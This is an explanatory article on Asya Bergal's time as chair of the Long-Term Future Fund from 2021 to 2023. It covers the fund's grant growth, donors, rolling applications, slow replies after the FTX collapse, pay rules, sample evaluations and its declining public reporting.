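# Asya Bergal as chair of the Long-Term Future Fund, 2021–2023

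## The fund, the chair and the growth in grants

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) pooled donations and made mostly small grants to people and projects working to reduce global catastrophic risks. Asya Bergal chaired it from February 2021 until autumn 2023. The fund began in 2017, and its managers announced in August 2026 that they were closing it to concentrate on other work. The fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives their reasons. EA Funds, the organisation that ran the LTFF, counted more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million over the fund's life.

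In December 2020 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund described their aim as improving "the long-term trajectory of civilization", with special attention to risks from advanced artificial intelligence and pandemics. That aim is based on longtermism, the view that the effects of present choices on people in the far future deserve great moral weight, since those people may vastly outnumber everyone alive today. Longtermism developed within effective altruism ("EA"), a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.

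EA Funds runs four funds, including the Long-Term Future Fund. In Bergal's time the other three covered animal welfare, global health, and the infrastructure of the effective altruism movement. Donors to each fund let its managers choose the recipients. From 2021 to 2023 EA Funds was a project of the charity Effective Ventures, which was still called the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2021.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was both Bergal's employer and one of the fund's largest donors. It is a far larger grantmaker close to the same movement. For 2026, it has committed $1 billion to charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends, nearly thirty times what the fund paid out in its whole existence.

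### Bergal's appointment

Before joining Open Philanthropy, Bergal worked as a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the likely course of AI, and as a trader and software engineer at a cryptocurrency hedge fund, according to Coefficient Giving's *Asya Bergal*.

Bergal became a fund manager in June 2020. Fund managers evaluate applications and vote on grants, usually alongside another job, and at that time they were volunteers. The five managers were Matt Wage, Bergal, Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka and Adam Gleave. Wage had been chair since mid-2019, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)* (2019).

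Between December 2020 and February 2021, EA Funds ran a private search for new managers and chairs, which Jonas Vollmer and Sam Deere (2021) describe in *EA Funds has appointed new fund managers*. Existing managers, trustees and advisers nominated candidates, and 66 new people applied across three funds. Candidates evaluated a sample grant and wrote up ideas for projects the fund might start itself. Candidates for chair also wrote a strategy for the fund. At least two reviewers graded most of the work without knowing whose it was, and a committee of four then weighed the results against references and interviews. Vollmer and Deere argue that a private search was justified because managers handle large sums and sensitive data, which makes a known record important. They concede that relying on informal references could produce an echo chamber, and they were unsure they had struck the right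 balance.

The committee appointed Bergal chair for a two-year term, with the spring 2021 round as a trial. She started at Open Philanthropy in April 2021. In August 2023 she announced that she would step down as chair by the end of October.

### How the fund decided on a grant

Anyone could apply. The chair assigned each application to one manager, who became its main evaluator. Managers refused some applications after only a quick look, which the fund called desk rejection. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a report on the grants of January 2022 to April 2023, gives an acceptance rate of 50.0% excluding desk rejections and 37.4% including them. These rates imply that managers desk-rejected about a quarter of applications.

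For the rest, the evaluator read the applicant's earlier work, asked for references or held an interview, and proposed a sum. Evaluators put more effort into larger requests. When an applicant asked for $1,571 to attend a summer school on science diplomacy, Bergal relied on a colleague's good impression and the applicant's view that the course would be useful.

Other managers then scored the proposal and voted. In the round covered by the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), four of the six managers gave the maximum score to a $35,000 grant for the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, one gave a lower score and one did not score it. The fund paid for projects that reached a minimum rating, its funding bar, which changed with the money available. Managers with a personal or professional tie to an applicant recused themselves. Evan Hubinger, for example, was mentoring the researcher Adam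 Shimi, so he took no part in the vote or the final discussion on Shimi's $60,000 grant.

The chair reviewed decisions at the end of the process. In 2021 a whole committee might already have scored a grant by then, so this review was one check among several. By 2023 most applications had only one evaluator, and Bergal was often the second person to review them. Her job in 2021 was mostly assigning applications, but by the end of her tenure she was also tracking deadlines and checking much of her colleagues' work.

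### The changes of 2021

Bergal began as chair with a regular team of herself, Gleave and Habryka. To add capacity, the fund brought in guest managers, who served for one or more rounds under supervision. Hubinger, Daniel Eth and Ozzie Gooen were the first, and Luisa Rodriguez followed in June and July. Vollmer and Deere hoped that guests would widen the range of views on the committee and give EA Funds a way to try out future managers. But they also foresaw that someone would have to train the guests and re-evaluate their recommendations, and that much of this work would fall to the chair.

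By the summer, the fund had made a larger change. Instead of running three rounds a year, each drawing around 50 applications, it now accepted applications on a rolling basis. Bergal pushed for the switch, though she credits the original idea to Gooen. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues announced it in *July 2021*, along with a new rule that let grantees choose whether to appear in the fund's public payout reports, in which managers listed a period's grants and explained some or all of them.

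### The growth in numbers

The table shows the fund's grant volume over Bergal's first three years at the fund. The 2021 rows come from the May and July payout reports and from *December 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues. The averages were calculated by simple division.

| Period | Applications | Grants | Money | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 211 | 34 | about $1.3M | $38,000 |
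| November 2020 to early April 2021 | – | 27 | $1.65M | $61,000 |
| Following months, through July 2021 | – | 18 | $0.98M | $55,000 |
| August to December 2021 | – | 34 | $2.08M | $61,000 |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | about $9.1M | $35,000 |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | – | 327 | $12.16M | $37,000 |

Between 2020 and the year from March 2022, applications rose about fourfold (4.2 times), grants nearly eightfold (7.7 times) and money sevenfold. Grants outran applications because the fund said yes more often. In 2020 it funded 16% of the applications it received, and in the later period 30%. These counts cannot show why. The applications may have been better, or there may simply have been more money to spend on them. (The published acceptance rate of 37.4% is higher than 30%, perhaps because it leaves out applications still awaiting a decision.)

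The average grant was about $35,000 to $38,000 in both the first year and the last, so the growth between them came from making more grants. The average in the 2021 reports was higher, at roughly $60,000, because of a few big awards such as $250,000 for a doctorate in AI safety and $305,000 for a summer fellowship. The surge of 2022 consisted mostly of small grants, but even a small grant needs someone to read the application, check references and make a decision.

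The pace had already picked up before then, and in the last five months of 2021 the fund made as many grants as in all of 2020. The grants in the three reports from 2021 total about $4.7 million, within the $3–8 million that the managers had expected in spring to spend. The 327 grants that followed bring the total to 406 grants and nearly $17 million. The fund therefore made about half of all its grants ever, by number and by value, between Bergal's first round as chair and April 2023.

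### Why the published totals differ

Anyone comparing the fund's documents will find several totals for what looks like the same thing. Most of the differences have dull explanations.

The last two rows of the table overlap, because the year from March 2022 falls wholly within the sixteen months that Bergal and colleagues cover. Adding them would count the same grants twice. Each row works out at about $760,000 a month. If spending was even, the total for calendar year 2022 was about $9 million. On that estimate, "$10 million" is a fair round figure for 2022, while "$12 million" fits the sixteen months and overstates the year by about a third.

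The amount recommended also differs from the amount paid. For the same sixteen months, Bergal and colleagues report $13.0 million recommended and $12.16 million paid, while the page's header shows $12.6 million. One approved grant of $220,000, to the AI safety researcher Alexander Turner, was still unpaid when the managers wrote the report. The December 2021 report has a smaller mismatch, with $2,081,577 in the text and $2,123,577 in the header.

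Sums could also change after approval. The July 2021 report first listed $572,000 for a forecasting tournament on existential risk, but another donor then covered $372,000 of it and the fund paid $200,000. The report's total of $982,469 must include the smaller figure, because with the larger one the listed grants would add up to well over that total. By contrast, the spring 2021 total of $1.65 million doesn't subtract the money the managers expected to get back. This was up to $220,000, including $120,000 from a cost-sharing deal over David Krueger's new AI safety lab at Cambridge. The starting point for measuring growth is also slightly uncertain, because one account puts 2020 spending at $1.3 million and another at $1.4 million. These differences are all too small to change the growth ratios much.

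### Who paid for the growth

Small donors alone could not have paid for this expansion. In spring 2021 the managers applied for $1–1.5 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which advises wealthy donors on grants. The main donor in its rounds is Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists a gift of $675,000 from Tallinn to the Long-Term Future Fund, and *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists another of $1,417,000. The two gifts total about $2.1 million, more than the Long-Term Future Fund spent in all of 2020.

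Those amounts came from a procedure called the S-process. In each round, six recommenders estimated how much good a further dollar would do for every applicant at each level of funding. The donors made similar estimates of how far to trust each recommender. Software combined the two sets of numbers into proposed grants, which the donors could adjust. The method favours applicants that at least one recommender is keen on, so the fund could receive a gift without all six rating it highly. Habryka, one of the fund's managers, was among the six in both rounds.

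Open Philanthropy gave the fund $2,583,000 at the end of 2021, according to *Long-Term Future Fund*, the forum edition of the December 2021 report by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues. That gift and Tallinn's second gift total exactly $4,000,000, which suggests that Open Philanthropy topped the fund up to an agreed target, though this is an inference from the arithmetic. At the fund's 2022 rate of spending, $4 million would last a little over five months.

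Bergal wrote in the same report that gifts from smaller donors would probably no longer be enough, and that the fund would rely mainly on large donors. The fund then had fewer large donors to choose from. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists no gift to the fund in either 2022 round, and the next gift, $692,000 from Tallinn, came only in the second half of 2023. In 2022, the first full year of rapid growth, Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the fund's money.

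## Open applications, the FTX collapse and slow replies

Under the old system, anyone who missed a deadline had to wait for the next round. *Apply to EA Funds now* lists the rounds scheduled through 2022, with decisions about four weeks after each deadline. Someone who missed the deadline of 13 June 2021 would have heard by 29 October, four and a half months later. Over the whole schedule, applicants would have waited about 12 weeks on average for an answer, assuming their projects were equally likely to be ready on any day and the managers didn't treat their cases as urgent.

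In June 2021, Vollmer announced the switch to rolling applications in *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime!* (2021). EA Funds aimed to decide on most applications within 21 days and on all of them within 42. Josh Jacobson, who had received money from the fund, welcomed the change. Jacobson knew of people who had found no round open when they needed one and had moved on to work they thought less valuable.

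### The case for an open form

Bergal made the same argument more broadly in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), the post announcing her departure. Other funders took applications only at set times or only for certain kinds of work. The Long-Term Future Fund was the only "anything, anytime" grantmaker, so it saw good projects that the others missed. She guessed that the switch had been a "pretty big boost" to the fund's impact.

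She gave some evidence for this in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, by Linchuan Zhang, Caleb Parikh and colleagues (2023), where the managers answered questions from the public. She estimated that only about 10% of the fund's higher-rated applicants had also applied to the programmes of Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, so the open form was bringing in people who mostly had not applied there.

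It is harder to show that these projects would otherwise have gone unfunded. Zhang, a fund manager, and Parikh, who led EA Funds, listed some of the fund's best grants in an appeal to donors, *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (2023). Even there, they conceded a "fairly high probability" that any given project would have found funding elsewhere in some form.

### Part-time managers and a busy chair

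Bergal also sharply criticized how the system worked in practice. Fund managers generally worked three to ten hours a week, and many did less than the five-hour minimum the fund asked for. They had no line manager, so nobody could count on them to work regular hours or keep track of deadlines, and Bergal included herself in that. After the fund moved from rounds to rolling applications, managers could no longer plan for one busy stretch, because the work was continuous and each application had its own deadline.

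Managers also kept leaving, usually to concentrate on their other work. Gleave, Hubinger and Rebecca Kagan joined as permanent managers and left during Bergal's time at the fund. This made Bergal's job harder, because the time she spent on an application was roughly inversely proportional to the main evaluator's experience at the fund. She described herself as "half-heartedly managing a small team" whose members rarely spoke to each other. She thought the job had become less enjoyable for them too, because they no longer discussed grants much.

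Habryka estimated in the September question session that the fund made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff. Open Philanthropy's longtermist community-building team made 350 to 450 with seven or eight, though its grants were much larger. If Habryka's staffing figure is right, the fund had less than three hours for each of the 90 applications it received a month, including time for references, votes and the chair's review.

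### How much the FTX collapse explains

The FTX Future Fund, a large grantmaker funded by the owners of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, began in 2022 and ended when the exchange collapsed that November. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers often mentioned the collapse when explaining their delays, but much of the growth in applications came before it. Bergal and colleagues report an average of 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023.

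The 2022 average includes two months affected by the collapse. If applications in November and December came in at the 2023 rate, the first ten months averaged about 65. On that assumption, more than half of the rise from 35 to 90 came before FTX failed. A shortage of money elsewhere can't easily explain that part, because the Future Fund was still making grants. The open form is a more likely cause, and Bergal called herself the person "definitely most responsible" for the increase in applications.

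Habryka argued that the fund would have handled the basics well if its volume hadn't grown about fivefold in one to two years, especially in the last eight months. The monthly figures show a smaller increase in applications, about 2.6-fold between late 2021 and early 2023, and reach fivefold only when measured from 2020. Another commenter in the same session replied that even a fivefold increase was a poor excuse if it had lasted that long, because the fund could have adapted, for instance by automating its deadline reminders. Zhang answered that the reminders were already automatic, and thought part of the problem was that people who ignore a first deadline find it easier to ignore the next.

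Still, the collapse hurt the fund. Bergal wrote that the fund had been less reliable over the past year, especially in the eight months since FTX failed. With less money in the field, each decision was harder and mattered more. Daniel Eth, a guest manager, thought the managers were deliberating longer over each grant as a result. Kagan left the fund because serving on the board of its parent charity, Effective Ventures, took too much time after the collapse. Donations also fell. In *EA Funds organisational update* (2023), Parikh attributed this partly to weak technology stocks and cryptocurrencies.

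### How long applicants waited

The fund's median reply time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days. Bergal gave the mean over all time as 54 days, though she called it "very unstable". Although the figures cover different periods, the much higher mean suggests that a small number of applicants waited a very long time, which Bergal confirmed.

These figures may also make the fund look faster than it was, because they presumably include quick rejections. Esben Kran asked twice, in August and September 2023, for the full distribution and for separate figures on accepted applications. Neither thread has an answer. Even the median was longer than the 2021 target of 21 days for most applicants.

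The complaint with the most serious consequences came from JJ Hepburn, who wrote in a comment on Parikh's update that dealing with EA Funds was "a significant part of my decision to shut down AI Safety Support". Hepburn had been involved in several projects and applications, and also expressed respect for the managers' hard and often thankless work. The comment was about EA Funds as a whole and didn't include details of what went wrong, so it is unclear how much the Long-Term Future Fund or slow replies were to blame. Parikh apologised for the bad experience and asked for feedback.

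One applicant reported a four-month wait and unanswered emails from the Long-Term Future Fund in *Lies and disrespect from the EA Infrastructure Fund*, a 2024 thread mostly about its sister fund. The comment doesn't say when this happened, so it may have been after Bergal left. A commenter in *I'm interested to know why we haven't seen Lightspeed Grants again?* complained of the fund's "large volume of slow decisions". This person mainly objected to the uncertainty, and considered a late decision worse than a long wait announced in advance.

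Ryan Carey pressed the same point in the September session. The website still promised a reply within eight weeks, and Carey understood that some applicants had to send several emails after the eight weeks had passed to learn anything. Carey argued that if the fund couldn't manage the basics, people who wanted an alternative to Open Philanthropy should look elsewhere. Zhang called this "very fair". Parikh disagreed, pointing out that mostly part-time staff had evaluated more than 1,000 applications in sixteen months, and that applicants complained about other funders too. Abraham Rowe, who had long raised money for nonprofits, guessed that a funder replying in two months was faster than 80% of foundations and that the usual wait was three to six months.

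Rowe's comparison suggests that the fund wasn't slow for a philanthropic funder, although it rests on one person's impression. It doesn't address Carey's criticism, which was based on the fund's own promise. Researchers planning their next job can allow for a three-month wait if they know about it, but may turn down other work if they expect an answer in three weeks. Zhang and Parikh agreed that the fund should have set more accurate expectations. Bergal had already strengthened the warning on the application form, which now advised people with urgent requests to apply to other funders as well.

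### A higher bar and grants on hold

At the end of 2022, the managers raised the funding bar because there was less money for longtermist projects. Bergal set the new bar by estimating funding gaps across the field, which implied that the fund should spend about $1 million a month. Bergal and colleagues calculate that 28% of the grants made earlier in 2022 would have failed the new bar, assuming managers' ratings had stayed consistent.

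By the summer of 2023, the fund couldn't afford all the grants that met even this stricter standard. It had $992,871 in reserve on 3 July, enough for about a month. Parikh expected $360,000 a month in new money, including a temporary donation match from Open Philanthropy, which left a gap of $640,000. The managers therefore put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of grants above the bar until they knew how much the fund could raise.

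If the mix of projects had stayed the same, of every 100 that the fund would have funded in early 2022, 72 would have passed the new bar and only about 43 would also have avoided the hold. The hold also made the delays worse. Zhang explained that keeping applications open and trying to refer them to other funders both took time, and that fundraising had taken priority over quick replies.

*May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports that the bar rose several more times in 2023, peaked around September, and then eased to about its early-2023 level as donations came in. The table compares the acceptance rates in that report with those for the previous sixteen months.

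| Period | Accepted, including desk rejections | Accepted, excluding desk rejections |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 37.4% | 50.0% |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 19.3% | 23.7% |

An applicant's chance of success roughly halved. The managers desk-rejected about 19% of applications in the later period, compared with about a quarter before, so a larger share of applicants went through a full evaluation and were still rejected. The 825 applications in the later period work out at 75 a month, fewer than in early 2023, so a rise in applications didn't cause the drop.

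If Bergal left at the end of October 2023 as planned, her term covered six of the eleven later months, May to October, including the September peak. Without monthly rates, it is impossible to tell how much of the decline happened during her term. The earlier period is also an imperfect baseline, because nearly six of its sixteen months came after FTX collapsed.

### What to do about it

Bergal's post set off a long argument about staffing. Kagan agreed with most of the post but thought the fund should hire a full-time chair, and managers with more time and less expertise. Kagan wrote that very busy managers with little guidance relied on their own networks and on other people's impressions of applicants. They found it easy to fund effective altruists and members of the closely related rationalist community, and were likely to miss good candidates they didn't already know. They also favoured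 individuals over ambitious new organisations, which take longer to evaluate.

This criticism weakens the main argument for an open form, because a manager short of time might still choose applicants they already knew. Zhang and Parikh had told donors that open applications let the fund rely on "formal channels rather than informal networks". Yet in a sample of about 200 applications, Parikh found that 50–60% of applicants had heard of the fund through the effective altruism community. This suggests that the form reached fewer outsiders than it might have, though it doesn't prove that the managers were biased, since the figure only describes who applied.

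Joel Becker wondered why hiring was so difficult. Becker reasoned that if grants near the bar differ little in value, an evaluator's expertise should matter less and the fund could hire from a wider pool. Becker suggested training junior evaluators, particularly to spot ways a grant might do harm. They would rate each project's risk and approve the safer ones themselves, and senior managers would check only the riskier ones.

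Bergal had found that weaker evaluators sometimes rejected excellent projects or overlooked a serious problem. She often couldn't tell from a summary whether this had happened, so she read the whole application herself, and hiring them added to her work. Parikh also thought that some grants looked marginal to newcomers but harmful to experienced managers. But Parikh had drawn a milder lesson from the fund's weaker hires, which was that the fund should avoid hiring more people close to its hiring standard, but should create junior posts and add managers to supervise the junior staff.

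Becker's plan depends on juniors recognising which grants are risky, which Bergal had seen them get wrong. Her experience is weaker evidence against Kagan's proposal, because the fund had tried less experienced people in a system with few hours and little training, and Kagan wanted to change both. Kagan admitted to never having done the hiring. Bergal didn't know whether faster decisions might be worth making somewhat worse ones, and said so. She also acknowledged that she had made recruitment harder, because she doubted that people doing good research should take on fund work.

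In September 2023 Bergal said the fund should take the more drastic step of bringing back rounds if it failed to hire more full-time staff, above all a chair, within a few months. Habryka had already started Lightspeed Grants, a separate grantmaker that worked in rounds, and had promised most applicants an answer in 30 to 60 days (Habryka 2023, *Launching Lightspeed Grants*). The commenter who criticised the Long-Term Future Fund's slow decisions said that Lightspeed's also took longer than expected, but praised how well it kept applicants informed.

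Bergal also considered turning the fund into a group of independent regrantors, people who each get a budget and choose their own grants. Regrantors could work when they liked, which might keep them from leaving. Gleave, for example, had left the fund but was a regrantor at Manifund, a newer funding platform. Bergal worried that if nobody had to read the incoming applications, the fund would miss many good ones. Regrantors could also be slow. Chris Leong had heard from someone at Manifund that it was easy to find volunteers but harder to get them to make grants.

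The fund eventually added staff. Zhang moved to EA Funds nearly full-time, and Zhang and Parikh planned to double the number of fund managers and cut the median reply time to about two weeks. In the 2024 thread, Parikh reported a median of 20 days and a mean of 25 for recent applications across all of EA Funds. A commenter objected that averages for recent applications leave out anyone who has been waiting longer. Parikh replied that counting only closed or only open cases generally changed the results by no more than ten days.

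## What the fund paid for and how much it published

Most of the fund's grants went to people working on AI safety or trying to move into it. Bergal and colleagues list roughly 260 grants for January 2022 to April 2023, with a one-line summary of each, but don't sort them by cause. About three-quarters were for AI, according to an unofficial hand count based on the summaries. About 15 were for biosecurity, totaling about 2% of the money recommended. Four were for forecasting, totaling about $340,000, nearly all of it for two projects on prediction markets. The rest included research on nuclear war, meetups for readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten, and a novel based on the effective altruism community.

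Grants ranged from $745 for a place on a training programme to $401,537 for a research group on AI governance. Many of the AI grants were stipends for three to twelve months of independent work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. Others paid newcomers to study, or bought them a computer or a course.

In June 2022 the fund gave $316,000 to SERI MATS, an eight-week programme that pairs new alignment researchers with established ones. At least seven later grants, totalling about $460,000, went to participants who wanted to continue their research. Zhang and Parikh quote an evaluator who considered applications from this group better than usual.

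The fund also supported doctoral students. Gleave explained why in the Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report, using the example of a student at Oxford who lived on about $21,000 a year. Gleave estimated that another $20,000 a year would free up two to eight hours of productive work a week, at a cost of $50 to $200 an hour. Gleave would gladly have paid $50 for an hour of a typical junior safety researcher's time, weakly favored paying $100, and leaned against paying $200.

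Gleave was more hesitant about paying for whole doctorates. Strong candidates can usually get money from universities or governments, so those who apply to a small fund are disproportionately people whom other funders have turned down. The $250,000 doctorate in the same report was an exception. The student had five offers, including from Oxford and Cambridge, but their nationality ruled out most British funding.

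### How managers set pay

Many managers used a rule of thumb that Parikh describes in an appendix to Bergal and colleagues' 2023 report. The manager estimated what the applicant would earn for similar work in industry in the same place, and took 70% of it. For a job paying $150,000, the benchmark would be $105,000. The fund paid the applicant's request if it was roughly that amount. Otherwise, the manager considered changing the sum, and was more willing to lower it than to raise it. Bergal and Parikh then reviewed the amount.

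Parikh defended these sums, which can look large for a charity, by pointing out that some grantees could earn more than $400,000 a year at AI companies and that a grant comes without health insurance, an office or much job security. Habryka used the same rule to balance the risk that low pay would keep talented people in industry against the risk that high pay with little supervision would attract "grifters".

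Habryka also thought self-employed people should get 20–40% more to cover costs that an employer normally pays. A manager who applied both rules would set stipends at 84–98% of industry pay, so grantees would make little financial sacrifice. After FTX collapsed, Habryka was no longer sure of the right level. Much lower stipends would drive some people away, but the field would cope better with the next loss of funding.

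The rule sets a price only after a manager decides that a project is worth funding. The price is based on what a person could earn elsewhere, so it can't show whether the work is worth that much.

### Three of Bergal's evaluations

In the July 2021 report, Bergal recommended a forecasting tournament on existential risk, run by Ezra Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Philip Tetlock. Tetlock is known for research on how accurately people predict events. The plan was for subject experts to choose ten long-run questions about existential risk and twenty short-run questions that would serve as early warning signs. The experts and a group of "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction, would then answer them.

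For questions about the distant future, where forecasts can't be checked for a long time, the organisers planned to split the superforecasters into two groups and reward each person for coming close to the other group's median. Teams of experts and superforecasters would then compete to write the most persuasive case for the superforecasters' answers. Members of the public would see the forecasts either alone or with explanations, to test how much good explanations help.

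Bergal argued mainly that outsiders would find the results credible. She guessed that the best existing estimates were those in *The Precipice*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, and expected Tetlock's reputation to make the new ones more credible. Accuracy mattered less to her argument. The design can test it only on the short-run questions, and on the long-run ones two groups can agree and both be wrong. The organisers knew less about existential risk than about forecasting, so she asked Max Daniel to check in regularly and introduce them to people in the field. They proposed a budget of $572,000, and the fund paid $200,000 of it.

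She also recommended $177,000 to turn the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) into an independent nonprofit. GovAI had been part of the University of Oxford, but its head, Allan Dafoe, had taken a senior post at the AI company DeepMind and could no longer lead it there. The money covered most of a $257,000 budget for legal costs, three months' salary for the person setting up the nonprofit, and the first two hires.

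Bergal guessed that GovAI had done the most good by training people who went on to do useful work, and she had found several of its reports informative. She worried that it would attract fewer talented people without Oxford's prestige, but hoped that its reputation and remaining links with Oxford researchers would make up for this.

The third case, from the December 2021 report, was much less certain to succeed. An applicant from Belgium asked for $250,000 to cover four years of tuition, housing and meals for a biology degree at the University of California San Diego, with the aim of reducing biological risks. A biosecurity researcher gave the applicant a good reference, and Bergal thought the applicant had a reasonable understanding of the subject. Without the grant, the applicant expected to work for several years first or take out a large loan.

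Bergal believed that a good American or British university raises a person's future impact, partly by bringing them closer to others who work on the long-term future. She chose to fund the degree at UCSD partly because a ranking website placed the university tenth in the world for biological sciences. But she worried that grants for undergraduate degrees were "unusually likely to attract applicants who feign interest in a priority cause".

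That worry is hard to dismiss, because the benefit depends on what the student does after graduating, and a grantmaker can't check an applicant's motives with much confidence. Bergal could cite years of work by the people involved in the tournament and GovAI, but for the degree she had a reference, a conversation and a view about universities. The fund still paid more for the degree than it contributed to either of the others.

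### What is known about results

In her departure post, Bergal named seven grantees whose grants she thought had been "great": Manifold Markets, the AI safety podcast AXRP, the AI safety communicator Robert Miles, the forecasting tournament, David Krueger, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, and SERI MATS. She had evaluated at least three of these herself. The list came without criteria or a matching list of failures. The fund had made around 400 grants since late 2020, so seven successes don't show how the average grant turned out.

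Managers could also find it hard to judge the work they paid for. Habryka recommended $100,000 for Kosoy in 2023, relying mainly on references and on Kosoy's contributions to other discussions. Habryka had engaged little with Kosoy's central research, which is highly mathematical, and couldn't find anyone to explain it simply. Habryka understood Alexander Turner's research and disagreed with its direction, but still thought the grants to Turner were probably among the fund's best in recent years, because Turner kept producing more insight than expected.

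Zhang gave the most detailed retrospective on a grant. It covers the $200,000 that the fund gave in early 2022 to the three founders of Manifold Markets, a website where people bet play money on future events. The original evaluation of this grant was Zhang's first substantial one. Zhang wanted to draw three strong engineers into work on the long-term future, valued them as a team, and gave little weight to whether prediction markets were a good idea.

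Zhang felt shaky about the $200,000 grant to Manifold when making it, but soon felt "really good" about it. By June 2023 Zhang had "grown more confused" about the grant's value, though Zhang was still broadly glad that Manifold existed. The team was doing as well as Zhang had hoped, or somewhat better. But investors no longer valued start-ups so highly, and the movement had lost much of its funding, so the money could have done more elsewhere. Zhang's account is useful because it separates how well a grantee performed from whether the grant was worth its cost, though it is still a manager's opinion of their own decision.

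The reports also include some clearer outcomes. A $27,000 grant led to a completed study of which islands could feed themselves if a nuclear war or volcanic eruption blocked the sun. Another researcher never took a $10,000 grant for a competition to find better ways to measure happiness. Gleave renewed support for Joe Collman's alignment research after finding several valuable insights in it, but noted that years of funding had produced little tangible output.

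Researchers at Giving What We Can, a charity that advises donors, named the Long-Term Future Fund a top-rated option in *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023). They thought the fund had strong applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them, and plenty of room for more money, and they knew of no clearly better choice for donors. They also wanted faster replies and more, better and more varied records of the reasons for grants. They blamed both weaknesses mainly on the growth in applications.

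This endorsement was cautious and limited. The researchers spent about ten working days on each organisation, including planning and discussion, and assessed only one other fund in the same field, run by the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy. Townsend thought that Longview's processes needed less improvement but couldn't say which fund did more good per dollar (*Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*, 2023). Experts in this field often disagree about whether a grant is beneficial, and Townsend's team had no deep expertise in it. Giving What We Can and EA Funds also belonged to the same charity, Effective Ventures, so the assessment was less independent than it looked.

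The researchers acted on their conclusion by planning, in the 2023 evaluations, to give the Long-Term Future Fund half the budget of their own new Risks and Resilience Fund. They relied on the Long-Term Future Fund until its managers closed it in 2026, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026). They declined to extend the rating to its replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, because that fund had new managers and a different remit, as Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* explains. The manager who wrote the Long-Term Future Fund's closing announcement likewise attributed the fund's record mostly to the judgement of particular people. The 2023 rating is therefore best read as a view of how one team chose grants, and it did not measure what the grants achieved.

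### From written reasons to a list

Outsiders had less and less information with which to judge that team. The table lists the four payout reports from Bergal's time as chair and the dates they appeared on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site.

| Grants covered | Number | On the forum | Written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2021 | 27 | May 2021 | long, for nearly all |
| Through July 2021 | 18 | January 2022 | long, for nearly all |
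| August to December 2021 | 34 | August 2022 | mostly short |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 | August 2023 | for 15 |

The early write-ups were detailed. Gleave's case for funding David Krueger's lab at Cambridge covered the lab's shortage of computing equipment, the quality of its prospective students, and the risk that it would spend unrestricted money on a student the fund wouldn't have chosen. The managers showed each write-up to the grantee before publishing it, which may have softened some criticism, but they still published plenty of doubts. Hubinger described one $100,000 grant as "quite marginal" and gave several reasons why it might be a mistake.

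By the end of 2021 the managers had more grants and too little time, so they wrote less. Bergal then stopped requiring the reports, and EA Funds set up a public database that lists the recipient, purpose and amount of each public grant. She had hoped managers would publish their reasoning anyway. In hindsight, she thought it obvious that they wouldn't without her active encouragement, though Zhang did write a post on lessons from grantmaking.

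The 15 explained grants are about 5% of the 327 and about 12% of the money recommended. Three of the 15 were still unpaid. In the previous report, Bergal had expected future reports to include more detail on large or especially interesting grants. Only three of the seven listed grants of $200,000 or more have written reasons. The largest, $401,537 for an academic group at GovAI, is described in one line. Grant amounts can also be unclear, since one project on the regulation of prediction markets appears at $71,000 in the write-up and $138,000 in the list.

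Bergal saw this as a choice between "contributing to the epistemic commons", meaning the knowledge and arguments that everyone in the field can use, and "making more (good) grants". She had always given more weight to making grants and still thought this was a good trade, though she accepted that others might disagree.

Whether publishing less was worthwhile depends on how many hours the write-ups took, which the managers didn't disclose, and on whether they recorded their reasons elsewhere. If they had kept full private notes, only outsiders would have lost information. But Giving What We Can found the fund's recorded reasoning too thin even with access beyond the public reports, so future managers may also have had less to learn from. Townsend did consider what the fund published more even-handed than the public reports on Longview's fund, which left out the case against each grant.

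### Unreported grants

The fund did not publish some grants, because grantees could opt out of public reporting from 2021. Bergal and Vollmer (2021), in *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees*, said that opting out would very rarely affect funding decisions for individuals and new organisations, but might slightly lower the chances of established ones.

Bergal explained that several people had not applied because they didn't want a public report. An applicant might fear for their job prospects, for example, or need money for mental health support. She wanted the fund to be the default source of money for individuals and new organisations, and judged that funding more people was worth the loss of openness.

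Two of the 34 grantees in late 2021 opted out of public reporting. Over the next sixteen months, 52 grantees opted out, about one in six, and their grants totaled $1.41 million, or 11% of the money recommended. These grants averaged about $27,000, well below the overall average, which fits Bergal's description of the grantees as individuals with personal reasons for privacy.

The 2023 list gives a purpose and an amount but no name for about 70 more grants, worth about $2.1 million. Counting both groups, the public couldn't see who had received more than a third of the grants and about a quarter of the money. One of the anonymous grants was $250,000 for "a large conference", and protecting the privacy of someone early in their career seems a less likely reason for withholding that name.

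Devon Fritz had proposed something similar to these anonymous entries in a December 2021 reply to the announcement. Fritz doubted that paying for mental health support was a good way to improve the long-term future, and wanted donors to at least know how much the fund spent on it. Bergal liked the proposal but thought grantees should be able to opt out of being listed even under a broad category. The resulting compromise left the 52 fully hidden.

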